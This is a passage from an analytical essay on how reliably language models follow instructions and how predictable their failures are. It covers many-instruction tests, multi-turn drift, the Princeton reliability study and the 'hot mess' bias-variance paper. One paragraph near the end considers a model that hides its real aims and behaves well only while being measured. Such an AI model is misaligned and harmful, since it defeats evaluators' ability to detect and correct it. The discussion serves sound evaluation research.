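The most effective remedy was to sample several answers and reject the bad ones. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B did with one, though the larger model has more than 15 times as many parameters. The gains levelled off at about 12 attempts. However, this method needs a way to recognise good answers. A program can count words, but it can't easily check whether an email is tactful or whether the user would have wanted a file deleted.

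### Many instructions at once

Most IFEval prompts contain one or two requirements, whereas a company's standing instructions to an agent may contain hundreds. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them.

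*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of such tests, reports that the models got worse in different ways as the number of instructions grew. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a roughly constant rate. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of instructions and then deteriorated quickly. This sudden drop could easily surprise users, because a model's performance on short lists doesn't predict it. But users can stay below the threshold once someone has measured it.

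Jaroslawicz and colleagues also found that models were more likely to follow earlier instructions than later ones. Kutomanov says this bias was strongest at around 150 to 200 instructions and almost absent in short lists. Its near absence in short lists would explain why *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect of position in lists of ten.

The 68% figure is already out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test with newer models, which included all 500 words. When Arize made the lists longer, DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 dipped once, at 4,000, but still included 99% at 5,000. These results deserve some caution because Arize sells software for monitoring AI agents and published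 them as a blog post. However, Arize first reproduced the 2025 results fairly closely with three of the original models.

The newer models also failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway, with a message that it could not complete the report within practical limits. Users can notice these failures more easily than a missing word among thousands, although Arize points out that they may have to read to the end of a half-finished report to find the message.

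Including a given word is about the easiest instruction to follow, because the word can go anywhere and rarely interferes with the others. The scores also count the share of instructions a model follows, which can be high even when hardly any response follows them all. If a model obeys each of 80 rules with an independent probability of 95%, it will obey all 80 less than 2% of the time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and their place in the prompt. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every response from each of the five models broke at least one, regardless of how the prompt presented the rules. Compliance of 95% may be fine for a list of style preferences, but not for a list of things an agent must never do.

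Models can fail to meet even a few requirements if they are difficult. For *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations of four to ten user turns that introduced one to three requirements along the way, and the model's last response had to meet them all. They kept a task only if a strong model had solved it at least once in eight attempts. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check, and the average was 25.1%. The models tested included no Claude model newer than Opus 4.6 and no closed OpenAI model, so the best current models may score higher.

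Most models succeeded about a third as often with three requirements as with one. A model that met a single requirement 41% of the time would therefore meet all three about 14% of the time, compared with 7% if its successes were independent. This looks like clustering again, but the task filter may have caused some of it by removing combinations that are too hard even for a strong model.

Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, writes that models often handle individual constraints proficiently. The IFEval results fit that claim, but when Xu and colleagues tested single requirements from a newer and harder set, the models met only 37.5% of them on average. High scores on familiar kinds of requirement evidently don't carry over in full to less familiar ones, as the critics would expect. Reasoning raised one Qwen model's score from 22.3% to 37.6%,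 so the weakness can be reduced, but the gap remains large.

### Instructions spread over a conversation

People often begin with a vague request and add the details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025) imitated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one of the original instructions, a boy called Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

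In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies one fact at a time. When the user says that he makes 20 an hour and wants 60, a model might answer three hours, then have to revise that answer when the user mentions the melting. A model could avoid this by waiting or by asking whether anything else affects the total.

Laban and Hayashi split 600 instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models over the course of a conversation. The instructions covered programming, databases, arithmetic, summaries and other work. They ran each combination ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. Models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the complete instruction at the start. To check whether splitting the instructions had lost information, they also gave models all the pieces at once in a list. Models then kept about 95%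 of their original performance, so the problem came from receiving the details gradually.

The decline could come from lower aptitude or higher unreliability. Aptitude is a model's score in its best runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile of ten runs), and unreliability is the gap between that score and the score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, so the models could usually still do the task, but far less dependably. Setting the sampling randomness to zero barely helped in conversations, because a slight difference early on can change the rest of the conversation.

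The models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier answers. Lenat and Marcus would see this as a failure to judge when a request needs a clarifying question. But it may be a habit rather than a lack of ability, since the models weren't told that the request was incomplete and training may well favour quick answers. Restating every detail at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, but the model didn't fully recover from its earlier attempts, since it scored 93% when given the complete instruction at the start.

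The simulated user was a language model that revealed details more slowly than most people would. But Laban and Hayashi also tested two models with fewer pieces, and both had the same problem even when the instruction arrived in two parts.

Models can also stop following a request that was complete from the start. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) took requirements from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky", and tested whether 11 models kept to them for 50 turns. Another language model judged the responses. Ten of the models were open, and several of those were small, so the averages don't describe the leading systems.

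| How the requirements arrived | Average fall in accuracy by turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, at the start | 26% |
| Three, at the start | 38% |
| Up to three, added over time | 63% |

The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models, fell by up to 12% with one requirement and up to 40% when requirements accumulated. When a new requirement replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its starting level and then fell again, faster than before. The models could therefore still follow a new instruction late in a conversation, but they followed it less reliably as the conversation continued.

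Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect of length between four and ten turns, and models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones. Their conversations were shorter, but it may matter more that they generated the earlier replies in advance with a strong model and tested only the last response. In the other two studies, each model continued from its own replies, including any mistakes. If models mostly go wrong by building on their own errors, a test that gives them earlier replies without those errors won't detect the problem.

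### Failing to comply and failing to understand

Requirements that a program can check are a narrow sample of what people ask for. *LiveBench* (2024) reused only 16 of IFEval's 25 types of requirement, dropping those that didn't reflect real use. IFEval also doesn't measure how well the model does the task, so a post about sleep could be nonsense and still pass if it had 400 words. Some of its items were also faulty. One required the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas while avoiding commas, and Dong and colleagues had to repair it.

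Tests that cover a broader range of requirements have to rely on less certain grading. Xu and colleagues also tested requirements of meaning and manner, such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide. Changing the language model that graded the answers moved scores by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Grading errors can be much larger. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten requirements on the same task, and Kutomanov reports that with ten, a judging model passed 66% of the answers while a program passed only 21%.

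A model may understand a requirement but still fail to meet it. Most people know what "around 450 words" means but would miss the target if they couldn't count as they wrote. Language models have a further difficulty because they process text as tokens, which don't correspond neatly to words or letters. Dong and colleagues suspect that this explains many word-count errors. They also suspect that models may not have learned which tokens contain lower-case letters, which would explain the poor results with capitals.

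Kutomanov's own experiment requires almost no language comprehension. It gives a model a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%, and only about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. There seems to be little to misunderstand in such a rule, so the model apparently lost track of the rules because there were too many.

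In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images while requirements accumulated over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22 points. A reminder adds no explanation, so a model that complies after one must already have been able to interpret the requirement.

This weakens the critics' explanation more than their conclusion, because a person who depends on an agent gains little from knowing that it understood a rule before losing track of it. The explanation does affect the remedy. Developers can repeat a forgotten rule or use a program to check whether the model followed it, but neither would help much if the model had misread the rule.

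The most important instructions for trust are usually prohibitions, and the evidence on those is mixed. Kutomanov cites a 2026 study in which models did a second task while following format requirements. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer, by up to 50%, and hardly fell for prohibitions. But when Dong and colleagues told six strong models to avoid certain words, the models complied with 94% of the prompts and passed all ten versions of only 70% of the items. Avoiding a word is also much simpler than obeying "don't share anything confidential", which requires the model to work out what counts as confidential.

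## Failing often and failing unpredictably

A model that obeys a prohibition 94% of the time might break it at random or only in requests of a certain kind. The failure rate is 6% in both cases, but a user would need different precautions. Critics of language models often complain both that the models fail a lot and that nobody can tell when they will. Step 4 of their argument, about foreseeing or limiting failures, depends mainly on the second complaint. A failure rate alone, high or low, doesn't establish whether people can trust a system.

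### What can be unpredictable about a failure

People can be uncertain about a failure in at least four ways:

- Whether the same task will succeed next time. An airline's agent approves a refund on Monday and refuses an identical request on Tuesday.
- Which tasks will fail. The agent mishandles every booking that includes an infant, but nobody has noticed the pattern.
- How much damage the failure will do. An agent that manages files might put a document in the wrong folder, or it might delete the folder.
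- Whether the failure will be of a kind that anybody had considered. Testers who checked for wrong refunds may never have asked whether the agent would send one passenger's itinerary to another.

Frequent random failures can be easier to manage than rare ones that occur in cases nobody can identify. Suppose an airline's program for sending booking confirmations loses 1 in 100 at random. The airline can resend any confirmation that a passenger doesn't acknowledge, and both attempts will fail for only about 1 in 10,000 bookings. It can also estimate how many complaints to expect, because the failure rate doesn't depend on who is flying.

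Now suppose a different program fails on only 1 booking in 1,000, but always when the passenger's surname contains an apostrophe, and nobody knows this. Resending a failed booking doesn't help, because it will fail again. The low rate also holds only for the airline's current customers. If the airline opens a route to Ireland and one in twenty of the new passengers has a name like O'Brien, the failure rate on that route will be 5%, fifty times what the airline planned for. Once somebody discovers the cause, though, this program becomes the easier one to manage, since staff can handle those bookings by hand until a programmer fixes the bug.

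Engineers have separate methods for dealing with the severity of failures and with unexpected kinds of failure. Rabanser and colleagues describe how aviation certification sorts hazards from minor to catastrophic and requires the worst to be the rarest. US nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. A car-industry standard covers "unknown unsafe scenarios", in which every component works as designed and the car still does something dangerous.

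These methods don't transfer easily to language models. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. To calculate it, engineers have to know what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face and under what conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of this is settled for agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may meet web pages, tools and requests that its designers didn't list. They therefore measure several aspects of behaviour rather than estimate a single probability of failure.

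### Two agents that succeed 60% of the time

Suppose agent A always succeeds on six of ten tasks and always fails on the other four, while agent B succeeds on three of five runs of every task. Both average a 60% success rate, which is all that most benchmarks report.

Outcome consistency, one of the measures Rabanser and colleagues use, separates the two agents. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the task's score is

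(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Agent A scores 1. Agent B scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

Another measure, pass^*k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* independent runs of the same task. Shunyu Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 for τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents talk to customers and change their bookings. If we treat agent B's record as a 60% chance of success on every run, its chance of passing the same task five times out of five is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Many benchmarks instead report pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and by that measure agent B looks better than agent A.

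| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Success on all five runs (pass^5) | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Agent B may be preferable for writing code, if a program can test each attempt and discard the bad ones. It would nearly always produce working code within five attempts, while agent A would never solve four of the tasks. Agent A is better for issuing refunds, where only the first attempt counts.

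Agent A's consistency is useful only to someone who knows which four tasks it fails, since a user who picks a task at random has a 60% chance of success with either agent. Consistency is valuable mainly because it makes testing informative. One run of agent A on a task shows how it will do on that task in future, whereas one run of agent B shows almost nothing about later runs.

Outcome consistency can fall when a model improves, which affects how we should read trends in it. Suppose a new model succeeds three times out of five at a task that its predecessor always failed. Most users would call this progress, but the task's score drops from 1 to 0.04. The score also depends on the number of runs. If agent B had a 60% chance of success on every run, it would pass some tasks five times out of five by luck, and its average score from five runs per task would be about 0.23.

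Real models resemble both agents. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to extract eight pieces of information about each of the 60 questions in a medical exam. Each model did this three times through its ordinary website. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 got everything right in two runs and failed the other completely. GPT-5.5 finished all three runs but got all eight pieces right for only about a quarter of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes in any run.

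Three runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, since one failure in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 90%. Some of the failures also came from the website, not the model. Kimi's run, for example, ended because it reached a limit on tool use. These complete failures were obvious to the user, but another kind was less obvious. The examiner had assigned a level of understanding to each question, and the models only had to copy it, but on one question four of them replaced it with a level of their own.

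### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others in which another group had found errors.

Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions and also received five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o. In further runs, tools failed with a probability of 20%, or the data arrived in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then judged whether the agent had broken any rule on a list, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity before opening an account.

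From these runs, Rabanser and colleagues calculated twelve metrics in four groups, which they call dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when formats change and when the request is reworded | Tool failures and formats do little harm; rewording still harms some models |
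| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them | Calibration improved; discrimination improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, and severity when a rule is broken | Fewer broken rules; severe cases rare |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. They suggest that consistency may be easier to achieve on τ-bench because its agents choose from a small set of tools, whereas GAIA's agents use the open web.

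Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, one of the newer models in the study, shows that the model is weaker in consistency than in robustness. On one benchmark, it had an accuracy of 62.8% and scored 0.95 for robustness and 0.61 for consistency. On the other, its accuracy was 79.5%, with 0.97 for robustness and 0.84 for consistency.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They usually chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they always fail the hard tasks, which gives the same consistency score as always passing them.

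The same effect might hide some progress over time, if newer models sometimes succeed at many tasks that older models always failed. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to newer models because of the settings used. Rabanser and colleagues set sampling randomness to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which are mostly recent, don't allow this and ran at their default settings. Even so, inconsistent answers are a problem for customers whatever the cause.

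### Knowing the odds and knowing which task will fail

The results on predictability bear most directly on step 4. Suppose agent A reports 60% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, since it succeeds on 60% of them, but its reports don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. If it instead reported 90% on the six tasks it passes and 80% on the four it fails, it would be poorly calibrated, but its discrimination would be perfect because every success would have a higher score than every failure. A user could then catch every failure by checking the tasks below 85%.

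Calibration improved most clearly in Claude models, though agents on τ-bench were still overconfident. Discrimination has stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than their predecessors. It has generally improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only the tasks with high confidence scores would have worked no better than keeping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The newer models are therefore better at estimating how often they succeed, but not reliably better at identifying which tasks they have failed.

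Rabanser and colleagues asked for these ratings after the agent finished each task. That timing is reasonable for a draft that somebody will review, but too late to stop a refund that the agent has already paid. Even if these ratings separated successes from failures well, they wouldn't show that an agent can warn people before it acts, which the study didn't test.

The improvement in rule-following is more encouraging. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules than earlier ones did, and each company's most capable model complied best. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Agents had to follow these rules, written in ordinary language, throughout a long conversation with a customer, so the result is some evidence against the claim that instruction-following remains as brittle as before when models improve. However, GPT-4o judged whether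 the agents complied, and the compliance score covers only the rules that the researchers listed, so it can't reveal kinds of violation that nobody anticipated.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each, and other software might give different results. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They used only 26 tasks on τ-bench, so a single task that goes from five successes to three lowers outcome consistency by almost 0.04. Faulty tasks also affect the results. Agents looked better calibrated on the 26 tasks than on the original 50, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. The researchers also miscalculated outcome consistency in an earlier preprint, but corrected the mistake in the version described here, which was published at the machine-learning conference ICML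 in 2026.

### Whether better models make the problem disappear

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can find and guard against, while the other fails on a different set each time. A sufficiently capable model would perhaps need no separate attention to reliability, because a model that gets everything right is perfectly consistent, and it is calibrated as long as it always reports full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but think it has little practical relevance. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones.

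Accuracy begins to ensure fairly consistent outcomes sooner than this reply suggests. If an agent's average success rate is 90%, its outcome consistency is at least (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and at 99% it is at least 0.96. But high accuracy doesn't limit the damage a failure can do, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time may delete a database in the other 1%.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't think people would tolerate an agent that fails unpredictably 1% of the time, at least when it acts alone and the stakes are high. They think unpredictability would stop mattering somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day at 99% accuracy and once every hundred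 days at 99.999%.

They also concede that reliability could be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would have reached 100% reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. That assumption is plausible, and many engineers would agree with it, but the data don't test it. Even if it is correct, developers might keep taking steps of equal difficulty, so the argument supports a long delay better than a permanent limit.

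### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Outcome consistency doesn't distinguish an agent that fails a task five times by making the same mistake from one that makes five different mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, motivated by the alignment question of whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

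They borrow a standard distinction from statistics. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has a bias. One that is right on average but gives a different reading each time has variance. In the same way, they divide a model's error over many runs of the same task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way, and 1 if its errors have no consistent tendency.

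To apply this to agents A and B, we count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so the ideal result is always 1. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its average squared error is 1 − *p*. The bias is the distance between the ideal and the agent's average result, so bias² is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*. Agent B's error-incoherence is therefore 0.6, while agent A's is 0 because all its errors come from tasks it never passes.

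If a model fails about equally often on every task, this version of the measure equals its success rate. A model like this that succeeds 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even though it rarely fails. The measure describes the character of a model's errors, not how many it makes.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on difficult science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. They typically collected at least 30 answers to each question. For programming, they applied the squared-error version above to the tests that each piece of code had to pass. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities of the answers.

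They first sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned on average. Error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. But models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might have caused the rise. To control for difficulty, they split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. The same happened when they split attempts at a programming task by the number of actions.

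Accuracy was about the same in both halves, so users can't treat an unusually long answer as a sign of error. The result only means that when a long answer is wrong, another attempt is more likely to produce a different answer.

The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. Hägele and colleagues gave general-knowledge questions to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate on all groups of questions, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest ones. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend they describe as noisy. This happened because bias shrank at much the same rate across all groups, while variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

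They found a similar pattern when they trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They take this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Larger reasoning budgets reduced error-incoherence slightly for most of the models. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. The o4-mini experiment averaged up to 32 answers. But averaging suits questions better than actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

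Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will often resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the critics would be right to worry about unpredictable behaviour, but there would be somewhat less reason to fear a coherent and hostile AI. Hägele and colleagues make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing in training, because a model could then pursue it consistently.

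### The dispute over the "hot mess"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong writer RobertM objected to both the paper's wording and its conclusions. The original version of the paper called its measure simply "incoherence", a word most people would use for muddled reasoning. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model would be extremely incoherent by the paper's definition but almost never wrong, and he saw no reason to expect it to be bad at pursuing a goal. He also thought the results on model size were mixed at best, with most showing that coherence stayed the same or increased in larger models.

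The researchers accepted part of this. One replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that they had studied only whether errors agree across samples, and that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. They revised both the article and the accompanying blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Another defended the general approach. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce errors but not to change the proportions of bias and variance in the errors that remain, so it is worth measuring how those proportions change as models grow.

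RobertM's criticism is convincing on model size. He points out that in Gemma3, another open model family the researchers tested, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Slight or noisy trends like these, together with an artificial task, are a weak basis for forecasts about far more capable systems. The result on length is stronger, and he says the researchers could have honestly reported it. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question can make many mistakes and still have low error-incoherence, so the result is not trivial, as one commenter claimed on the grounds that harder tasks naturally cause more mistakes.

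*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a better alternative explanation. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify only one or two of the answers, while a long chain can justify more of them. The link between longer reasoning and more varied answers would then come from the questions and tell us little about the models. This could explain the multiple-choice results even after the control for difficulty. It fits the programming tasks less well because they have no fixed list of answers, although a longer attempt at those also offers more ways to go wrong.

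The sharpest disagreement is about deception. RobertM complained that the research more or less assumes models don't hide their real aims. One of the researchers answered that a model that did would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would show up as bias. That is true if the model acts on its aims during the test. A model that behaved well whenever it was being measured would make only ordinary mistakes during the test, and those could be as erratic as any other model's. The measurements therefore show how models fail when they attempt their assigned task, but they can't rule out a different pattern in a model that is only pretending to attempt it.

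## Whether failures can be anticipated

Consistency and error-incoherence describe failures that have already happened. Before trusting an agent with a goal, somebody needs to know which tasks it is likely to get wrong. That prediction could come from the person giving the instruction, an engineer with a statistical model of past results, or the system itself. Because they have different information, a failure that surprises one may be predictable to another.

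### How well people predict errors

People tend to assume that a machine will struggle with the questions they would struggle with themselves. The 2024 *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues tested this assumption on 32 models from three families, all released between 2020 and 2023. The models did five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits;
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters;
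- naming the largest city within a given distance of another;
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level;
- transforming information, such as turning a patient's notes into an alphabetical list of drugs.

The researchers gave the models each kind of task in 15 different phrasings. They also asked people how likely a person would be to fail, and used the answers to rate the difficulty of every question from 0 to 100.

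Models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty is a useful guide to where models fail. But it didn't identify a set of questions that people could safely leave to the models. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. The only nearly error-free results were GPT-4's on the easier science questions.

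The models also gave little warning of their failures. Early models often gave non-answers, which made the failure obvious. By GPT-4, these had almost disappeared, and wrong answers had replaced many of them. Models also did not generally decline more often as the questions got harder.

In a second experiment, people judged whether a model's answers were correct and often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. They made few enough errors to count as safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Human reviewers therefore may not catch the failures that people don't predict.

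The participants were mostly not experts, and specialists might have caught more errors. The study also left out models that use tools or long chains of reasoning. In an online addendum, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave examples from four later models. One of these, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Because the examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, they show that it persisted in the first reasoning models but not how common it was.

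### How people generalise from what they have seen

People also form expectations by watching a system work. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

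For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change how well people expected it to do on the other. When their expectations did change, they followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. A wrong answer was more likely to change them than a right one. For instance, someone who sees a model fail a chemistry question will probably expect less of it on a question about metabolism.

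An example from the study shows how these habits can make a better model worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model can answer every question the first can, and more.

A user who tries out the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. The user then sees the second model solve multivariable calculus and assumes it can do all of mathematics. If the user gives it an equal number of each of the three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong. The second model fails more often because people don't expect its particular combination of abilities.

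Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their right and wrong answers matched people's expectations. Higher scores are better. Each column of the table represents a user who relies on the model only when their confidence that it will answer correctly meets the column's threshold. More cautious users give more weight to errors, so at the 99% threshold a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

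| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. People tend to quote the second result, but it is fragile. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013, each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the small language model trained on the survey estimated the human expectations.

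The absolute level of the scores is more informative than the ranking. At the 99% threshold, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions the model then gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that they would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This holds for all eight models, so the problem was not limited to the most capable one. But the participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model, and someone who had used GPT-4 for months would presumably predict its errors better.

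### Human difficulty and newer models

Those two studies describe older models. More recent work has mostly compared models' errors with how difficult people find the same questions, and the two match only loosely. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. For 339 of these, it has error rates based on hundreds of thousands of test-takers, which are much better evidence of human difficulty than a survey.

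When models answered immediately, the human error rate explained 27% of the variation in their average accuracy across problems. When models could reason first, it explained 18%. Part of the decline may be because few mistakes were left to explain, since with reasoning GPT-5.1 got 93.2% of the problems right and Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4%. But people would hardly expect some of the remaining errors. In three families of open models, reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one on 2% to 5% of the easier problems.

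Other tests also found models succeeding where people fail, and failing where people succeed:

- In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. Accuracy still generally rose with the number of people who got a puzzle right.
- *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes word puzzles in which people easily found "data", "toon" and "papa", while models missed them more than 92% of the time.
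- *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that trivial versions of well-known puzzles were not always easier for models than the originals.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) warns that as models get better at reasoning, human difficulty ratings may become a worse guide to what models find hard. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), however, compared people's and models' wrong answers to abstract visual puzzles and found that weaker models' errors were the easiest to distinguish from human ones. Stronger models may therefore fail on different questions from people but make more humanlike mistakes than weaker models do.

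The word puzzles also show that a failure can be both surprising and regular. Nobody would guess that a model would miss "papa", but anyone who had seen the results could predict it with more than 90% accuracy. Those three words all repeat a letter, which may or may not be the reason. Which puzzles were hard also seemed to be more similar between models than between any model and people. If so, one model's results may predict the next model's failures better than human intuition does.

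### Predicting success from the demands of a task

An outside observer can use such records systematically. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ADeLe, which describes tasks and models on the same scales. Some of its developers also worked on the *Nature* study.

The method has 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven measure demands on general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five measure demands on knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about where someone will look for an object moved without their knowledge might rate 4 for working out what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

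A language model rates 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on these scales. The system under study then answers the questions. Its ability on each scale is, roughly, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a system has an ability of 2 on a scale and a new question demands 4, it will probably fail, and the scale gives a reason for the failure.

Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate the chance that a particular system would answer a particular question correctly. The model's inputs were the question's ratings on the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They did this for 15 systems, the most capable of which was OpenAI's o1.

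The score in the table measures discrimination, which is the chance that a question the system got right had a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A benchmark average also scores 0.5 because it assigns every question the same chance of success.

| Questions to predict | Score | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
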